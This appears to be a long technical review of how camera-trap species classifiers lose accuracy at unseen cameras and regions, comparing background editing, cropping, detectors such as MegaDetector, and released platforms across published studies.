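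Macro F1 also depends on which species are in the test. On a separate set of 32 unseen cameras, the same ResNet-50 had a macro F1 of 37.4, higher than on the main test, but a lower accuracy of 62.7%. Koh and colleagues attribute this to differences in the species present and in the share of empty images. *Improving Baselines in the Wild* reports that scores on these two sets of cameras correlate only weakly. A developer who chooses the model that scores best on one set of new cameras may therefore choose the wrong one for the next set.

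Koh and colleagues point out a more basic problem with tests of this kind. The images from unseen sites may simply be harder. For example, suppose a model trained to count wheat heads in European fields does worse in North America. If the wheat there grows more densely, even a model trained on local images would do worse. A better comparison keeps the test images fixed and changes the training data. When they moved one of ten tissue slides from a new hospital into a tumour detector's training set, accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so those nine had not been too hard for the model. For iWildCam, they relied on the random assignment of several hundred cameras to make the two tests about equally difficult. That is reasonable with 48 test cameras but riskier with the nine in the original experiment.

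Their results also bear on whether training for invariance beats ordinary training, which the theory could not settle. On iWildCam, it mostly did not:

| Training method | What it adds to ordinary training | Macro F1 at unseen cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Nothing | 31.0 |
| CORAL | Pushes the features from each camera towards the same averages and correlations | 32.8 |
| Group DRO | Minimises the error at the worst training camera | 23.9 |
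| Invariant risk minimisation | Penalises features that need a different final step at each camera | 15.1 |

The gain from CORAL is only slightly larger than the variation between repeated runs of ordinary training. The score for invariant risk minimisation is probably not a fair test of the idea, because Koh and colleagues suspect that the usual estimate of its penalty goes wrong when a camera has few images, and half of the locations have 194 or fewer. Differences in species mix between cameras may also lower the score, since they can make even an animal's shape fail the invariance test.

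*Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* added unlabelled photographs to eight of the datasets and found that many methods for using them did no better than ordinary training on the labelled images, or did worse.

Scores at unseen cameras have nevertheless risen considerably, mostly because of better starting models. Wizwand's *Multiclass Classification on iWildCam WILDS 2.0 (OOD)*, a web page that collates published results, lists 41.4 for ordinary training of a large vision transformer and 46.0 for FLYP, a way of fine-tuning CLIP. CLIP is a model trained on a vast collection of captioned images to match pictures with text. Two-thirds of the gain from 31.0 to 46.0 came from using the larger model with ordinary training. *AutoFT* (2024), a method that searches automatically for a better training objective, improved on FLYP by 6.0 points, which puts it at about 52. That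 is higher than the 47.0 that the first ResNet-50 scored at cameras it already knew. Stronger models also do better at familiar cameras, so these gains don't show that the gap between seen and unseen cameras has closed.

### From one region to another

Tabak and colleagues (2019) trained a ResNet-18 on 3.7 million North American images and tested it in Canada and Tanzania. Schneider and colleagues cite an accuracy of 81.8%, from a single unseen location and for four species of hoofed mammal. They attribute the fairly small loss of accuracy to the many backgrounds in the training set and to the use of only one test location. Large hoofed mammals that are already in the training set also make an easy test. Tanzania's wild animals are almost all different species from those in North America, so a test there can show whether the model detects an animal, but hardly whether it can identify the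 species.

*From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) describes DeepFaune-SSA, which classifies African wildlife in cropped images. It had a macro F1 of 0.991 on withheld crops from its own data and 0.902 on datasets from elsewhere. This nine-point drop overstates the effect of the move, because only the lower score includes the detector's mistakes. Accuracy on the outside datasets stayed between 0.894 and 0.913 in desert, savanna and woodland, which suggests that the classifier doesn't depend on the background of any one habitat. This evidence is indirect, since a model could also score similarly in all three habitats by learning the background of each.

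In *WildIng*, Santamaria and colleagues gave CLIP an adapter, which is a small set of extra layers that learns from new images while the rest of CLIP stays unchanged. They trained the adapter on 230,971 cropped images from the Serengeti and then tested the model on photographs from *Recognition in Terra Incognita*. Its accuracy fell from 84.77% in Africa to 16.17% in America.

The drop of nearly 70 points is between two different tasks. The Serengeti set has 46 classes and the American one has 16, and the animals are mostly different. CLIP can attempt the American animals only because it compares a picture with written names, and a user can supply new names at any time. But the adapter was trained to separate savanna animals, not to tell a bobcat from a coyote, so it could have done badly even if it ignored the scenery.

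A comparison on the same American photographs, with the same list of names, is far more informative:

| Training beyond CLIP's original data | American sites in the "seen" set | American sites in the "unseen" set |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.14% | 34.67% |
| Adapter trained on Serengeti images | 27.45% | 16.17% |
| Adapter trained on images from the "seen" American sites | 79.45% | 69.10% |

The African training made the model less than half as accurate at the unseen American sites as it had been with no wildlife training. Both models were tested on the same images and species names, so neither a harder test nor a different list of species can explain the drop. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because the standard deviation was 3.37 points when Santamaria and colleagues repeated the Serengeti training with 100 random seeds. The images were recognisable, since an adapter of the same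 kind scored 69.10% on them after training at other American cameras (last row).

Santamaria and colleagues attribute the trouble partly to changes in background, lighting and other conditions, but it is at least as plausible that the model forgot some of what it had learned before. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) used a tool that breaks CLIP's internal activity down into recognisable features, such as "ladder" or "red paint", and found that only 19% of the original features survived ordinary fine-tuning. However, they retrained CLIP's image network itself, which an adapter leaves unchanged, so their result is better evidence that fine-tuning can cause forgetting in general than that forgetting occurred here.

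WildCLIP, another model in the same comparison, gives more direct support. It was also trained on Serengeti photographs, and a version with a safeguard against forgetting scored 40.17% at the unseen American sites, five percentage points better than plain CLIP. Training on African backgrounds therefore does not have to reduce accuracy elsewhere. This result came with lower accuracy in the Serengeti, where WildCLIP scored 69.53% and the CLIP adapter scored 84.77%, so WildCLIP may have learned fewer cues of every kind.

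The researchers' own remedy, WildIng, combines images with text. One model describes the animal in the cropped image, and the system compares both the image and the description with ChatGPT's descriptions of each species. A phrase such as "spotted coat" should mean the same in Tanzania and Arizona. WildIng scored 50.06% at the "seen" American sites and 39.96% at the "unseen" ones, compared with 42.41% and 37.55% for the model it started from. The gain at the unseen sites is only slightly larger than the variation between random seeds. When three other language models were tried in place of ChatGPT, accuracy at those sites was between 20% and 23%. WildIng's 90.74% on the Serengeti comes from a separately tuned version, so no single model achieved both the African and the American results.

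These figures also help interpret the 2018 experiment. Neither plain CLIP nor the Serengeti adapter had special training on either set of American cameras, so the labels "seen" and "unseen" don't apply to them. Yet both did worse on the unseen set, as did all nine models in the comparison. The nine cameras that Beery and colleagues drew for their unseen test therefore seem to have been harder, a possibility that Koh and colleagues warned about. Plain CLIP lost 4.5 points between the two sets, and the adapter trained in America lost 10.4. Subtracting one loss from the other is crude, but it suggests that unfamiliarity caused somewhat more than half of the adapter's loss and harder pictures caused the rest. Error in the original experiment more than doubled, so new sites very probably still have a real effect, though a smaller one than the headline figure.

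### Three regions of Japan

Moving a model between regions of the same country can also cause problems. For *SATOYAMACT*, Inoshita, Hisayama and colleagues (2026) collected 12,642 cropped images from three parts of central Japan where farmland and woodland intermingle and where deer, boar and macaques damage crops. About three-quarters are infrared images taken at night. The researchers trained on two regions and tested on the third, using five species: sika deer, wild boar, Japanese macaque, raccoon dog and Japanese hare. All five were on the label list throughout, so the main objection to the comparison between Africa and America doesn't apply here.

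They repeated the test with four versions of the backbone, the pretrained network that turns an image into features. In two, they left the backbone fixed and trained only a simple classifier on top, and in the other two they fine-tuned the whole network.

| Backbone | Mie | Wakayama | Shizuoka | Wakayama's gap to the average of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioCLIP, fixed | 83.9% | 59.3% | 81.6% | 23.5 points |
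| DINOv2, fixed | 97.5% | 80.3% | 95.5% | 16.2 points |
| ImageNet transformer, fine-tuned | 88.4% | 72.5% | 95.7% | 19.6 points |
| BioCLIP, fine-tuned | 86.1% | 62.8% | 93.4% | 27.0 points |

Wakayama was the hardest region with every backbone tested, by 16 to 27 points, so Inoshita and colleagues conclude that the gap doesn't depend on the backbone. But the choice of backbone still matters a great deal to anyone working in Wakayama. DINOv2, which learned from images without labels, made about half as many errors there as the fixed BioCLIP, a model built for biology.

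Special training methods helped less. The researchers tried CORAL, Group DRO, and DANN, which trains the features so that a second network cannot tell which region an image came from. (Beery and colleagues tried a version of this idea in 2018 and gained nothing.) With Group DRO, Wakayama's gap in macro F1 shrank from 0.143 to 0.085 because the score in Mie fell from 0.536 to 0.430. The score in Wakayama hardly moved, from 0.371 to 0.375. CORAL and DANN both did slightly worse in Wakayama than ordinary training. When the researchers fine-tuned a whole network instead of only the final classifier, Group DRO again failed to help, with an accuracy of 71.0% in Wakayama compared with 72.4% for ordinary training.

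Inoshita and colleagues infer from these failures that the difficulty lies in the data rather than the training method, but their tests can't establish this. Withholding one region leaves only two for training, and with so few, a method can easily learn a regional cue as if it were a stable one. The failure of CORAL or Group DRO here is little evidence of how either would perform with twenty regions.

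The researchers also withheld one camera position at a time within Wakayama and trained on the others. The fine-tuned ImageNet transformer then scored between 78.4% and 92.7% at the five main positions, compared with 72.5% when it was trained without Wakayama images. This is an easy new-site test because the positions lie close together, three of them in the same stand of trees. Still, the result suggests that much of the loss in accuracy comes from the lack of training images from the region rather than from the images being too hard to classify. Local images brought no such benefit with the fixed BioCLIP backbone, whose accuracy at the same positions ranged from 47.2% to 66.1%. Its features apparently do not separate the animals in Wakayama well, however the classifier on top is trained.

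Region and camera type also changed together. All the images from Mie are photographs, while those from Wakayama and Shizuoka are video frames. To check whether this explained the gap, the researchers left out Mie and trained the BioCLIP classifier on one video region and tested it on the other, in both directions. It scored 53.1% in Wakayama and 83.6% in Shizuoka, so the difference between photographs and video cannot fully explain the gap. However, the model tested in Shizuoka had up to 5,454 crops to learn from, while the one tested in Wakayama had at most 2,452. The two regions also recorded video in different formats, and the test cannot separate the effect of region from any other differences between their cameras.

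The species mix also changed. Raccoon dogs dominate the images from Mie, deer and boar those from Wakayama, and deer and macaques those from Shizuoka. A model trained without the Wakayama images therefore has few boar in its training data relative to the number in the Wakayama test images. Its errors fit this pattern, since it labelled some boar, hares and raccoon dogs in Wakayama as deer with a confidence of 0.97 to 0.99.

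### Leaving the uncertain images to experts

Since no training method closed the gap, Inoshita and colleagues looked at a way of working around it, called selective prediction. The software keeps its answers for the images it is most confident about and passes the rest to a person. With the fixed BioCLIP backbone, the results were:

| Share of images the model keeps | Mie | Wakayama | Shizuoka |
|---|---|---|---|
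| 100% | 83.9% | 59.3% | 81.6% |
| 90% | 88.5% | 62.9% | 86.9% |
| 70% | 94.8% | 71.7% | 95.1% |
| 50% | 98.7% | 81.5% | 98.6% |

In Wakayama, accuracy was 81.5% on the half of the model's answers that were kept, which implies about 37% on the half that went to the experts. Confidence therefore still helped identify which answers to check, even in the region where the model did worst. If the experts made no mistakes, about 91% of all labels would be right.

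However, this remedy would require experts to review half of the Wakayama images, and almost one in five of the remaining labels would still be wrong, compared with little more than one in a hundred in the other two regions. Experts would not see confident mistakes, such as the boar that the model labelled a deer with 0.97 confidence. Switching to DINOv2 gave 80.3% accuracy in Wakayama without expert review, nearly as high as the BioCLIP model's accuracy on the half of the images that experts would not review. The obvious next step is to combine DINOv2 with expert review.

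A user in a new region would also struggle to choose the threshold. The researchers tried temperature scaling, a standard correction that makes a model more or less confident overall. It brought confidence closer to accuracy in Mie and Shizuoka, but in Wakayama the average gap between the two grew from 8.8 to 14.7 points. Confidence was also less useful in Wakayama for telling unfamiliar species from known ones. The model was more confident about a known animal than about an unknown one 96% of the time in Mie and 66% of the time in Wakayama, while guessing would give 50%.

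### One loss, several possible cues

A drop in accuracy does not show which cue failed. *Is conservation AI ready?*, a study of species identification in Colombia, reports that vegetation, infrared lighting, camera placement, animals' posture and the local mix of species can all change when a model is used in a new place. A test at a new site keeps little constant except the set of species that could appear, and in a new region that set usually changes too.

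The individual errors don't establish the cause either. In one example from Beery and colleagues, the classifier labeled a bobcat at an unseen site as a cat in all three frames of a burst, with an average confidence of 0.82. The cause could be the background left in the crop, a camera that the model associated with cats, or the resemblance between the two animals. The classifier labeled another bobcat as a raccoon, with a confidence of 0.84, which the researchers attribute to an unfamiliar pose. If they are right, the model failed on a cue from the animal itself, and a different background would not have helped. Koh and colleagues think that models trained on iWildCam probably learn to associate particular species with particular locations, but they offer this only as a possible explanation for the drop in performance.

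In a narrower test, Inoshita and colleagues used only sika deer and varied the lighting. A model trained on daytime colour images recognised 63% of the deer in infrared images, and one trained on infrared images recognised 75% of the deer in daylight. Because the test used one species, neither the local mix of species nor a missing label can explain the errors. But deer may stand in different places and behave differently at night, and the photographs show different deer on different occasions. Isolating the background as a cue would require an experiment that changes only the background.

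## Experiments that remove or change the background

An animal won't appear in exactly the same pose at two cameras, so researchers who want to change only the background edit photographs. Some paste the animal onto a new background, and others crop most of the background out. A third method leaves the photograph unchanged and uses a heat map to estimate which pixels affected the model's prediction. Editing also has side effects, which a fair test has to separate from the effect of the background.

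### Pasting animals onto other backgrounds

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, tested models on ImageNet photographs from nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, reptile and fish. An algorithm traced the outline of the object in each photograph and cut it out. The researchers then made empty scenes by removing the objects from other photographs and covering each hole with tiles of the surrounding background. They pasted each object into one of these scenes and ran the models on the resulting images.

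To separate the effect of the scenery from that of the unnatural edges and lighting that pasting can leave, the researchers made two versions. In one, the new scene came from the same class, so a dog replaced another dog. In the other, the scene came from a class chosen at random. Both versions have the pasting faults, but only the second breaks the link between scenery and class. The difference in accuracy between them measures how much a model relies on that link. The results for ResNet-50 were:

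| Test images | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes only |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited photographs | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Object in a scene from the same class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object in a scene from a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Scene with no object (chance is 11%) | 17.8% | 43.6% |

The ImageNet model's accuracy fell 20 points between the first and third rows. It lost 14 of those points even when the new scene came from the right class, so only 6 are due to misleading scenery. Misleading scenery lowered the accuracy of the model trained on nine classes by 14 points. Across all the networks, the drop due to misleading scenery was 6 to 14 points after training on ImageNet and 13 to 22 after training on the nine classes. Xiao and colleagues checked whether ImageNet's finer classes or larger number of images explained the difference, and found no evidence for either.

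They also report that for 87.5% of objects, at least one background made the model name the background's class instead of the object's. This figure counts an object if any background in a large collection fools the model, so it doesn't measure how often a model would fail in a new forest, where an animal stands in front of whatever happens to be there.

Training a model on objects in random scenes made it rely less on scenery. It was 17.3 points more accurate than an ordinary model on random scenes, but less accurate on unedited photographs. The shape model in the deer example similarly scored lower in its home region.

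A newer test measures how much accuracy falls as the background becomes less suitable for the object. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, removed the objects from 1,137 photographs, filled the holes with software that generates plausible scenery, and pasted in objects from 918 classes. They ranked each pairing by how differently ten ImageNet classifiers represent the pasted object and the original. For example, a hen is a closer match for a scene that held another bird than for one that held a television. Accuracy fell by roughly 9 to 19 points from the closest pairings to the most distant in all 35 models, including CLIP. Pasting faults can't easily explain this, because every picture was a composite and the decline remained after corrections for the object's size, position and visible edges.

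Moving a camera-trap model from Arizona to Kenya mostly swaps one mammal's surroundings for another's, so the change should be near the mild end of this scale. However, natural scenes caused most of the interference. In some scenes, more often those with human surroundings, accuracy rose as the match got worse. ImageNet photographs also tend to show their subjects large and well lit. A blurred animal at night gives a model less information to weigh against the background, so the loss of accuracy on camera-trap images could be larger.

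### What a heat map can show

A common kind of heat map highlights the pixels where a slight change would most affect the score for the model's answer. Xiao and colleagues show such maps for two photographs. The model trained on random scenes had more of its highlighted pixels on the object than the ordinary model did, which agrees with its better accuracy on those scenes.

On its own, a map like this can mislead. In the earlier example of a deer-shaped animal on grass, the grass adds 2.20 to the log-odds of "deer" and the shape adds 1.39, so a map of these contributions would show the grass as the stronger cue. But without the grass, the model would still classify the animal as a deer, with a probability of 80%. We can work this out by subtraction because the contributions in that example add up. In a real network they interact, so the only way to find out what the model does without the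 grass is to remove it.

It is also possible to make the opposite mistake and judge a faulty model sound. Bersch and colleagues examined a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into small patches and combines them into one summary before answering. They worked out which class each patch favoured. In some wrong answers, many patches favoured the correct object, but the final summary didn't. A map of those patches would highlight the animal even though the model's answer was wrong. Using the patches to re-rank the model's answers raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points, though only on the images the researchers had used to develop the method. In most of the extra errors in scenes that didn't suit the object, few patches favoured the object.

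### Cropping camera-trap images

Cropping is the easiest of these tests to run on camera-trap images, because most wildlife software already does it. Researchers train and test one classifier on crops and another on whole images, then compare their scores. In *To crop or not to crop*, Ahumada, Beery and colleagues (2024) found that cropping improved macro F1 by around 25% over whole images on a very large dataset with many rare species. Cropping also improved results on two public datasets.

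Cropping also enlarges the animal, so the gain may not come only from removing the background, which is the explanation *A deep active learning system for species identification and counting* (2019) gives for a similar gain. Suppose an animal is 200 pixels wide in a photograph 2,048 pixels wide, and the classifier takes images 256 pixels wide. Shrinking the whole photograph leaves the animal 25 pixels wide, whereas a tight crop keeps all 200.

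*Automating Visual Recognition of Leprosy in Wild Chimpanzees* (2026) partly tests whether cropping helps by removing the background or by giving the animal more pixels, although its classifiers look for signs of disease instead of identifying species. Two of the three networks did modestly better with full frames at 896 pixels than at 224, and all three did best with crops. But a distant animal still gets fewer pixels in a large frame than in its own crop, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the two effects.

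A better approach is to compare the gain at familiar and unfamiliar cameras. Enlargement should help at both, while removing the background should help mainly where the background is new. Vyskočil and Picek (2024), in *Towards Zero-Shot Camera Trap Image Categorization*, made this comparison on the images from the American Southwest that Beery and colleagues had used. They also tried masking, in which a program called Segment Anything traces the animal's outline and removes the remaining background from the crop. Averaged over their three networks, the results were:

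| Input to the classifier | Familiar cameras | Unfamiliar camera | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 84.6% | 55.9% | 28.7 points |
| Crop | 89.0% | 75.7% | 13.3 points |
| Crop with the background masked | 87.3% | 73.5% | 13.8 points |

Cropping reduced the error by 4 points at familiar cameras and by 20 points, from 44% to 24%, at the unfamiliar one. This is the pattern to expect if scenery was misleading the whole-image models. The evidence is limited, though, because these are validation images, and all the validation images from unseen sites in this dataset come from a single camera. If animals passed farther from that camera, the enlargement from cropping could explain some of the extra gain.

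The study also covered New Zealand and Central Europe. Cropping reduced one network's error from 14.0% to 3.4% in New Zealand and from 12.5% to 7.8% in Central Europe. Neither comparison separates familiar cameras from new ones, so the halved error at new locations applies only to the American images.

Masking did not close the gap that remained after cropping. If the scenery left in the crop had caused that gap, removing the scenery should have narrowed it. However, Segment Anything often failed on infrared images and small animals, so some masks probably also damaged the image of the animal. The gap shrank slightly, from 15.1 to 13.7 points, with the network that lost the least overall accuracy from masking.

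Vyskočil and Picek also tested a method that needs no training on camera-trap images. The pretrained network DINOv2 compares a new photograph with a store of labelled ones and copies the label of the closest match. It scored 83.2% on the American crops, one point below the best trained classifier, but 74.4% on whole images. Its training could not have taught it to associate any species with these cameras, but the closest match may have shown similar scenery rather than the same species. The method is zero-shot only in the sense that nobody retrains the network, since it still needs labelled examples.

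### Five levels of disturbance in Borneo

In *Can CNN-based species classification generalise across variation in habitat*, Norman, Bischoff and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of changing habitat within a single region. Their photographs came from one project in Malaysian Borneo, where ecologists had graded each camera's surroundings on a five-level scale: undisturbed forest, disturbed forest, heavily disturbed forest, scrub and open ground. The researchers withheld a tenth of the cameras at each level for testing and kept only the 14 classes that appeared on at least two cameras at every level. They trained Inception-v3 on every combination of levels, holding the total number of training images constant.

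The table gives the average macro F1 on the withheld cameras.

| Training images from | Whole images, levels in training | Whole images, unseen levels | Crops, unseen levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| Four levels | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.73 |

In a separate test on new bursts from cameras in the model's training data, the average was 0.76 for whole images from the same disturbance level. Moving to a new camera in the same kind of habitat therefore lowered the average by about 0.44, and moving to a different kind of habitat lowered it by only another 0.05. These differences are approximate because the two tests used different selections of images, but they suggest that the model had learned the views from particular cameras far more than the general look of logged or unlogged forest.

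Cropping helped more than adding habitats. A model trained on crops from one level scored 0.62 on unseen levels, while one trained on whole images from four levels scored 0.41. Adding levels raised the crop model's score to 0.73, which Norman and colleagues take as a sign that background differences still affect crops. That is plausible, but four levels also include more cameras, with more varied light, distances and poses. The mix of species changed too, because the researchers let the number of images per class vary. More varied training images helped, but the experiment can't separate the effects of these differences.

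Cropping also depends on the detector finding the animal. The researchers used version 3 of MegaDetector, which found nothing in some photographs that people had labelled as containing an animal, mostly because only part of a leg or tail was visible. They left these photographs out of the main comparison. Counting them as mistakes lowered the crop model's accuracy by 5 points. Including them lowered the whole-image model's accuracy by only 1 point, because it could still make predictions for them.

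One remedy is to send images without a box to a second classifier trained on whole images. In the American test, Vyskočil and Picek got about 50% accuracy when they treated every such image as empty and about 68% when they used a second classifier. But this reintroduces the background in the images where the animal is hardest to see.

### Why detectors transfer better than classifiers

Cropping works in a new region only if the detector works there, but detecting an animal is in some ways easier than identifying its species. The right answer is "animal" for both a kudu and a moose, so a change in the local mix of species matters much less. A mammal with an unfamiliar coat usually still looks like an animal. Developers can also train a detector on images from every continent, whereas photographs of moose do little to help a classifier distinguish between Borneo's civets.

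Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, pair MegaDetector, a general detector for all projects, with a small classifier for each project. In six regions of Idaho, MegaDetector's average precision ranged from 0.885 to 0.988. It did well on snowy photographs even though its camera-trap training images contained no snow. It sometimes mistook branches and rocks for targets.

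Later studies measured how many animals MegaDetector missed. *Streamlining camera trap image workflows with MegaDetector©* (Martin and DeWitt, 2025) tested it in Ontario forests because only about 10,000 of its millions of training images came from eastern North America. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* tested two versions in three African countries, and *Optimizing the automated recognition of individual animals to support population monitoring* tested it on African wild dogs.

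| Images | Missed | What the study counted |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya, Namibia and Malawi, version 6 | 1.6% | Images with an animal |
| Kenya, Namibia and Malawi, version 5a | 2.3% | Images with an animal |
| Ontario, version 5a | 1.4% | Images with a target species, person or vehicle |
| African wild dogs | 17.4% | Individual dogs |

These rates are not directly comparable, because a user can lower the miss rate by accepting less confident boxes, which also produces more false alarms. In Ontario, the 1.4% miss rate came from a threshold so low that staff could discard only 38% of the photographs. Martin and DeWitt then raised the threshold but kept every photograph within 15 minutes of a confident detection. They could then discard 83% of the photographs while missing only 0.8% of the occupied ones. Results varied between the ten cameras, probably in part because of the stumps, foliage and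 boulders in view, so scenery seems to affect the detector too.

The wild dog figure counts every animal in a group, and 526 of the 531 missed dogs had no flank visible. *Pytorch-Wildlife* (2024) reports a recall of 0.85 for a compact version 6 of MegaDetector, a gain of 12 points, which implies that version 5 had a recall of only 0.73 even on validation images from its own development. These figures are not evidence that MegaDetector works better in Malawi than on the images its developers chose.

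Small and fast animals are a clearer weakness, though here the difficulty lies more with the animal than the background. In *Habitat sharing and interspecies interactions in caves used by bats*, a study in the Republic of Congo, MegaDetector detected every animal except insects and fast-moving bats, and gave false alarms in 2.3% of photographs. The Applied Ecologist's *Turning camera-trap overload into actionable wildlife monitoring in African rainforests* (2026) reports that another system, DeepForestVision, can miss rodents and squirrels moving quickly at night.

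MegaDetector succeeds in new places partly because its developers added images of those places to its training data. According to the user guide, they added data from Borneo in the version after the one Norman and colleagues used, and more images of rodents, reptiles and small birds in 2022. A detector without such broad training does much worse. In the African comparison, two detectors trained on a single regional collection to find and name animals found nothing in about a quarter of the images.

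*From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* attributes this to their single-stage design, because its own two-stage system used the same regional data. But the two-stage system also includes MegaDetector, which was trained on millions of other images and works at twice the resolution. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of the design from that of the training data, and the variety of MegaDetector's training images probably explains much of the two-stage system's better performance.

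In the same study, SpeciesNet found an animal in 97.7% of the African images but gave the right species in only 53%. Naming transferred less well than finding, but these figures overstate the difference, because in another 32% of the images SpeciesNet gave a correct but broader answer, such as the cattle and antelope family for a buffalo. It gave a wrong species or a wrong group in only about 11%.

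### What remains after cropping

Cropping images to the animal does not eliminate the problem, so background is not its only cause. In the American images, the gap was still about 13 points on crops, and the 2018 classifier's error more than doubled at unseen cameras with crops as well as whole images. The losses in WildIng and in the Japanese regions also occurred on crops.

A crop still contains some ground and foliage, so these results don't rule out scenery as a cause of some of the remaining loss. It also keeps the flash glare, blur, camera height and the animal's pose.

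Some mistakes on crops seem to come from the animals' appearance. The African classifier that produced the 1.6% miss rate labelled 93 impalas as common duikers, 90 spotted hyenas as jackals, 76 aardvarks as giant pangolins and 68 elands as bongos. The animals in each pair have similar builds, and the photographs were often taken in infrared at night. Neither giant pangolins nor bongos occur in the test images, so an accurate list of local species could have prevented those two confusions without any change to the background. But the four confusions make up only about an eighth of the classifier's errors.

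Removing scenery can also remove useful information. When Bersch and colleagues placed objects on plain black, white or patterned backgrounds, accuracy was 12 to 16 points lower than on the original photographs. Cropping tightly around an animal and enlarging the crop to a standard size hides the animal's size, which may be one of the better ways to tell a wild cat from a leopard.

Two of the experiments show roughly how much of the loss cropping prevents. At the unfamiliar American camera, cropping reduced the gap from 28.7 points to 13.3, or by about half. In Borneo, moving to new cameras lowered macro F1 by 0.30 with whole images (from 0.74 to 0.44) and by 0.10 with crops (from 0.87 to 0.77), so cropping prevented about two-thirds of the loss. The whole images came from four disturbance levels and the crops from all five. Background could account for less of the loss than these estimates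 suggest, because enlarging the animal may also have helped, or for more, because the crops still contain some scenery.

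## Released wildlife models on their users' own cameras

Many ecologists download a model that someone else trained, or upload their photographs to a website that runs one, instead of training their own. The model's developers may never have seen a picture from the user's cameras. The results still depend on the scenery and the mix of species, but also on whether the model can give the labels the user needs.

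### Four platforms on four continents

Vélez, McShea and colleagues (2022), in *An evaluation of platforms for processing camera-trap data using artificial intelligence*, tested released tools on photographs that the tools' developers had not used for training. The photographs came from the Kgalagadi in southern Africa, Montana, the Orinoquía region of Colombia, and Asia. The Colombian set was the largest. Fifty cameras spaced a kilometre apart took its 112,247 images between January and July 2020, according to *Chapter 2 Camera-trap data* in the team's online guide.

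Three of the tools identified species. Wildlife Insights, a website run by Google and several conservation organisations, covered 993 species from around the world. MLWIC2 covered 58 from North America, and Conservation AI covered animals from Britain, South Africa, Tanzania and North America. The tools missed many animals, with recall for individual species below 0.70 on nearly all the datasets. Precision was above 0.90 for some species, so the labels the tools gave for those species were usually right.

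Part of the problem was that few of the tools' labels matched the experts' labels. For the Colombian images, the team plotted Wildlife Insights' results for only three species (horse, puma and collared peccary), but for 13 genera and 16 families. MLWIC2 couldn't identify a Colombian animal unless its species also lives in North America. Broader labels usually scored better. Conservation AI had an F1 of 0.95 for "mammal" in Montana, a label that helps with sorting photographs but doesn't identify the species. Wildlife Insights did transfer well to ostriches in the Kgalagadi, with an F1 of 0.99, probably because nothing else there looks much like one.

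These scores show what a user could expect, but not how much accuracy the tools lost in a new region, because the team had no comparable test from the regions where the tools were trained. The results for finding animals are easier to interpret because the label "animal" means the same thing everywhere. The table compares MegaDetector with MLWIC2's separate model for distinguishing images with animals from empty ones, both at a confidence threshold of 0.65.

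| Images | MegaDetector precision | MegaDetector recall | MLWIC2 precision | MLWIC2 recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kgalagadi | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.38 | 0.85 |
| Colombia | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Asia | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.74 |

In the Kgalagadi, more than 60% of MLWIC2's "animal" labels were false alarms. Its training images came from ten American states, while MegaDetector's came from around the world, so the difference in their results is consistent with the idea that varied training data helps a detector work in new regions. MegaDetector still missed 22% of the animals in the Asian set at this threshold.

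Whether missed animals or false labels do more harm depends on how the ecologist uses the data. *Essential tools but overlooked bias* used simulations to test occupancy models, which estimate the share of sites that a species uses, and found that precision was the strongest predictor of their accuracy. When precision was low, making a species easier to detect increased the error. A tool with high precision and mediocre recall is therefore the safer kind for this purpose, although poor recall can also bias the estimates, especially for rare or nocturnal species.

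### One model at 546 cameras

The platforms that Vélez and colleagues tested are now several years old. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (Jeon, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model, BioCLIP 2, at 546 cameras from 17 datasets. Each camera in the test, called StreamTrap, had more than 1,000 usable images spread over at least six months.

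BioCLIP 2 can name over 800,000 species. Like CLIP, it matches images with written names. Jeon and colleagues gave it the list of species expected at each camera and averaged its accuracy over species, so that rare species counted as much as common ones.

BioCLIP 2 scored above 90% at 161 cameras and between 50% and 80% at 162, so about as many users would find it excellent as would find it unreliable. Its confidence only moderately predicted which group a camera belonged to. Unfamiliar scenery may not explain the whole spread, because the number of species also varies between cameras. Guessing would score 50% with two species but only 10% with ten.

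A user with poor results might label some local photographs and train the model on them. To test this, the researchers chose 20 cameras that covered a wide range of starting accuracies and divided each camera's record into periods of about 30 days. For each new period, they trained the model on labelled images from all the earlier periods and tested it on the new one. The last two columns of the table separate the ten cameras where the model did best without local training from the ten where it did worst.

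| Training on the camera's own images | All 20 cameras | Best ten | Worst ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8% | 85.9% | 65.8% |
| Ordinary training on past periods | 53.2% | 55.2% | 51.3% |
| Researchers' recipe on past periods | 82.2% | 85.9% | 78.5% |
| Researchers' recipe on all periods | 90.4% | 91.7% | 89.2% |

Ordinary training reduced accuracy at all 20 cameras, in one case from 66.0% to 11.4%. The recipe did much better but still reduced accuracy at five cameras. Almost all of its average gain came from the ten cameras where the untrained model did worst, so a user whose model already works well has little reason to train it.

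The last row uses training images from the same periods as the test, so it isn't a realistic option. It shows roughly what the model could achieve if past images resembled future ones.

### Why training on one camera can hurt

At the average camera in StreamTrap, the two most common species made up about 71% of the images. Those two had about 4,500 images together, while the two rarest had about 49. A model trained on such a collection learns to predict the common species. Because a camera photographs only the animals that walk past, the training images may also include no examples of a species that turns up the next month.

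The model's tendency to favour certain species lowered its accuracy more in this test because the test contained equal numbers of each species within a period. The loss would probably be smaller for someone who only wanted most of the photographs labelled correctly, since the favoured species are also the ones that appear most often.

A cue can fail at a single camera for the same reasons it fails in a new region, because the scenery and species mix also change over time. Jeon and colleagues measure the change in species mix by adding up how much each species' share of the images rises or falls from one period to the next. If deer fall from 70% to 40% and boar rise from 30% to 60%, the total is 0.6. One camera in the study averaged 0.77 over its whole record, and another averaged 0.12.

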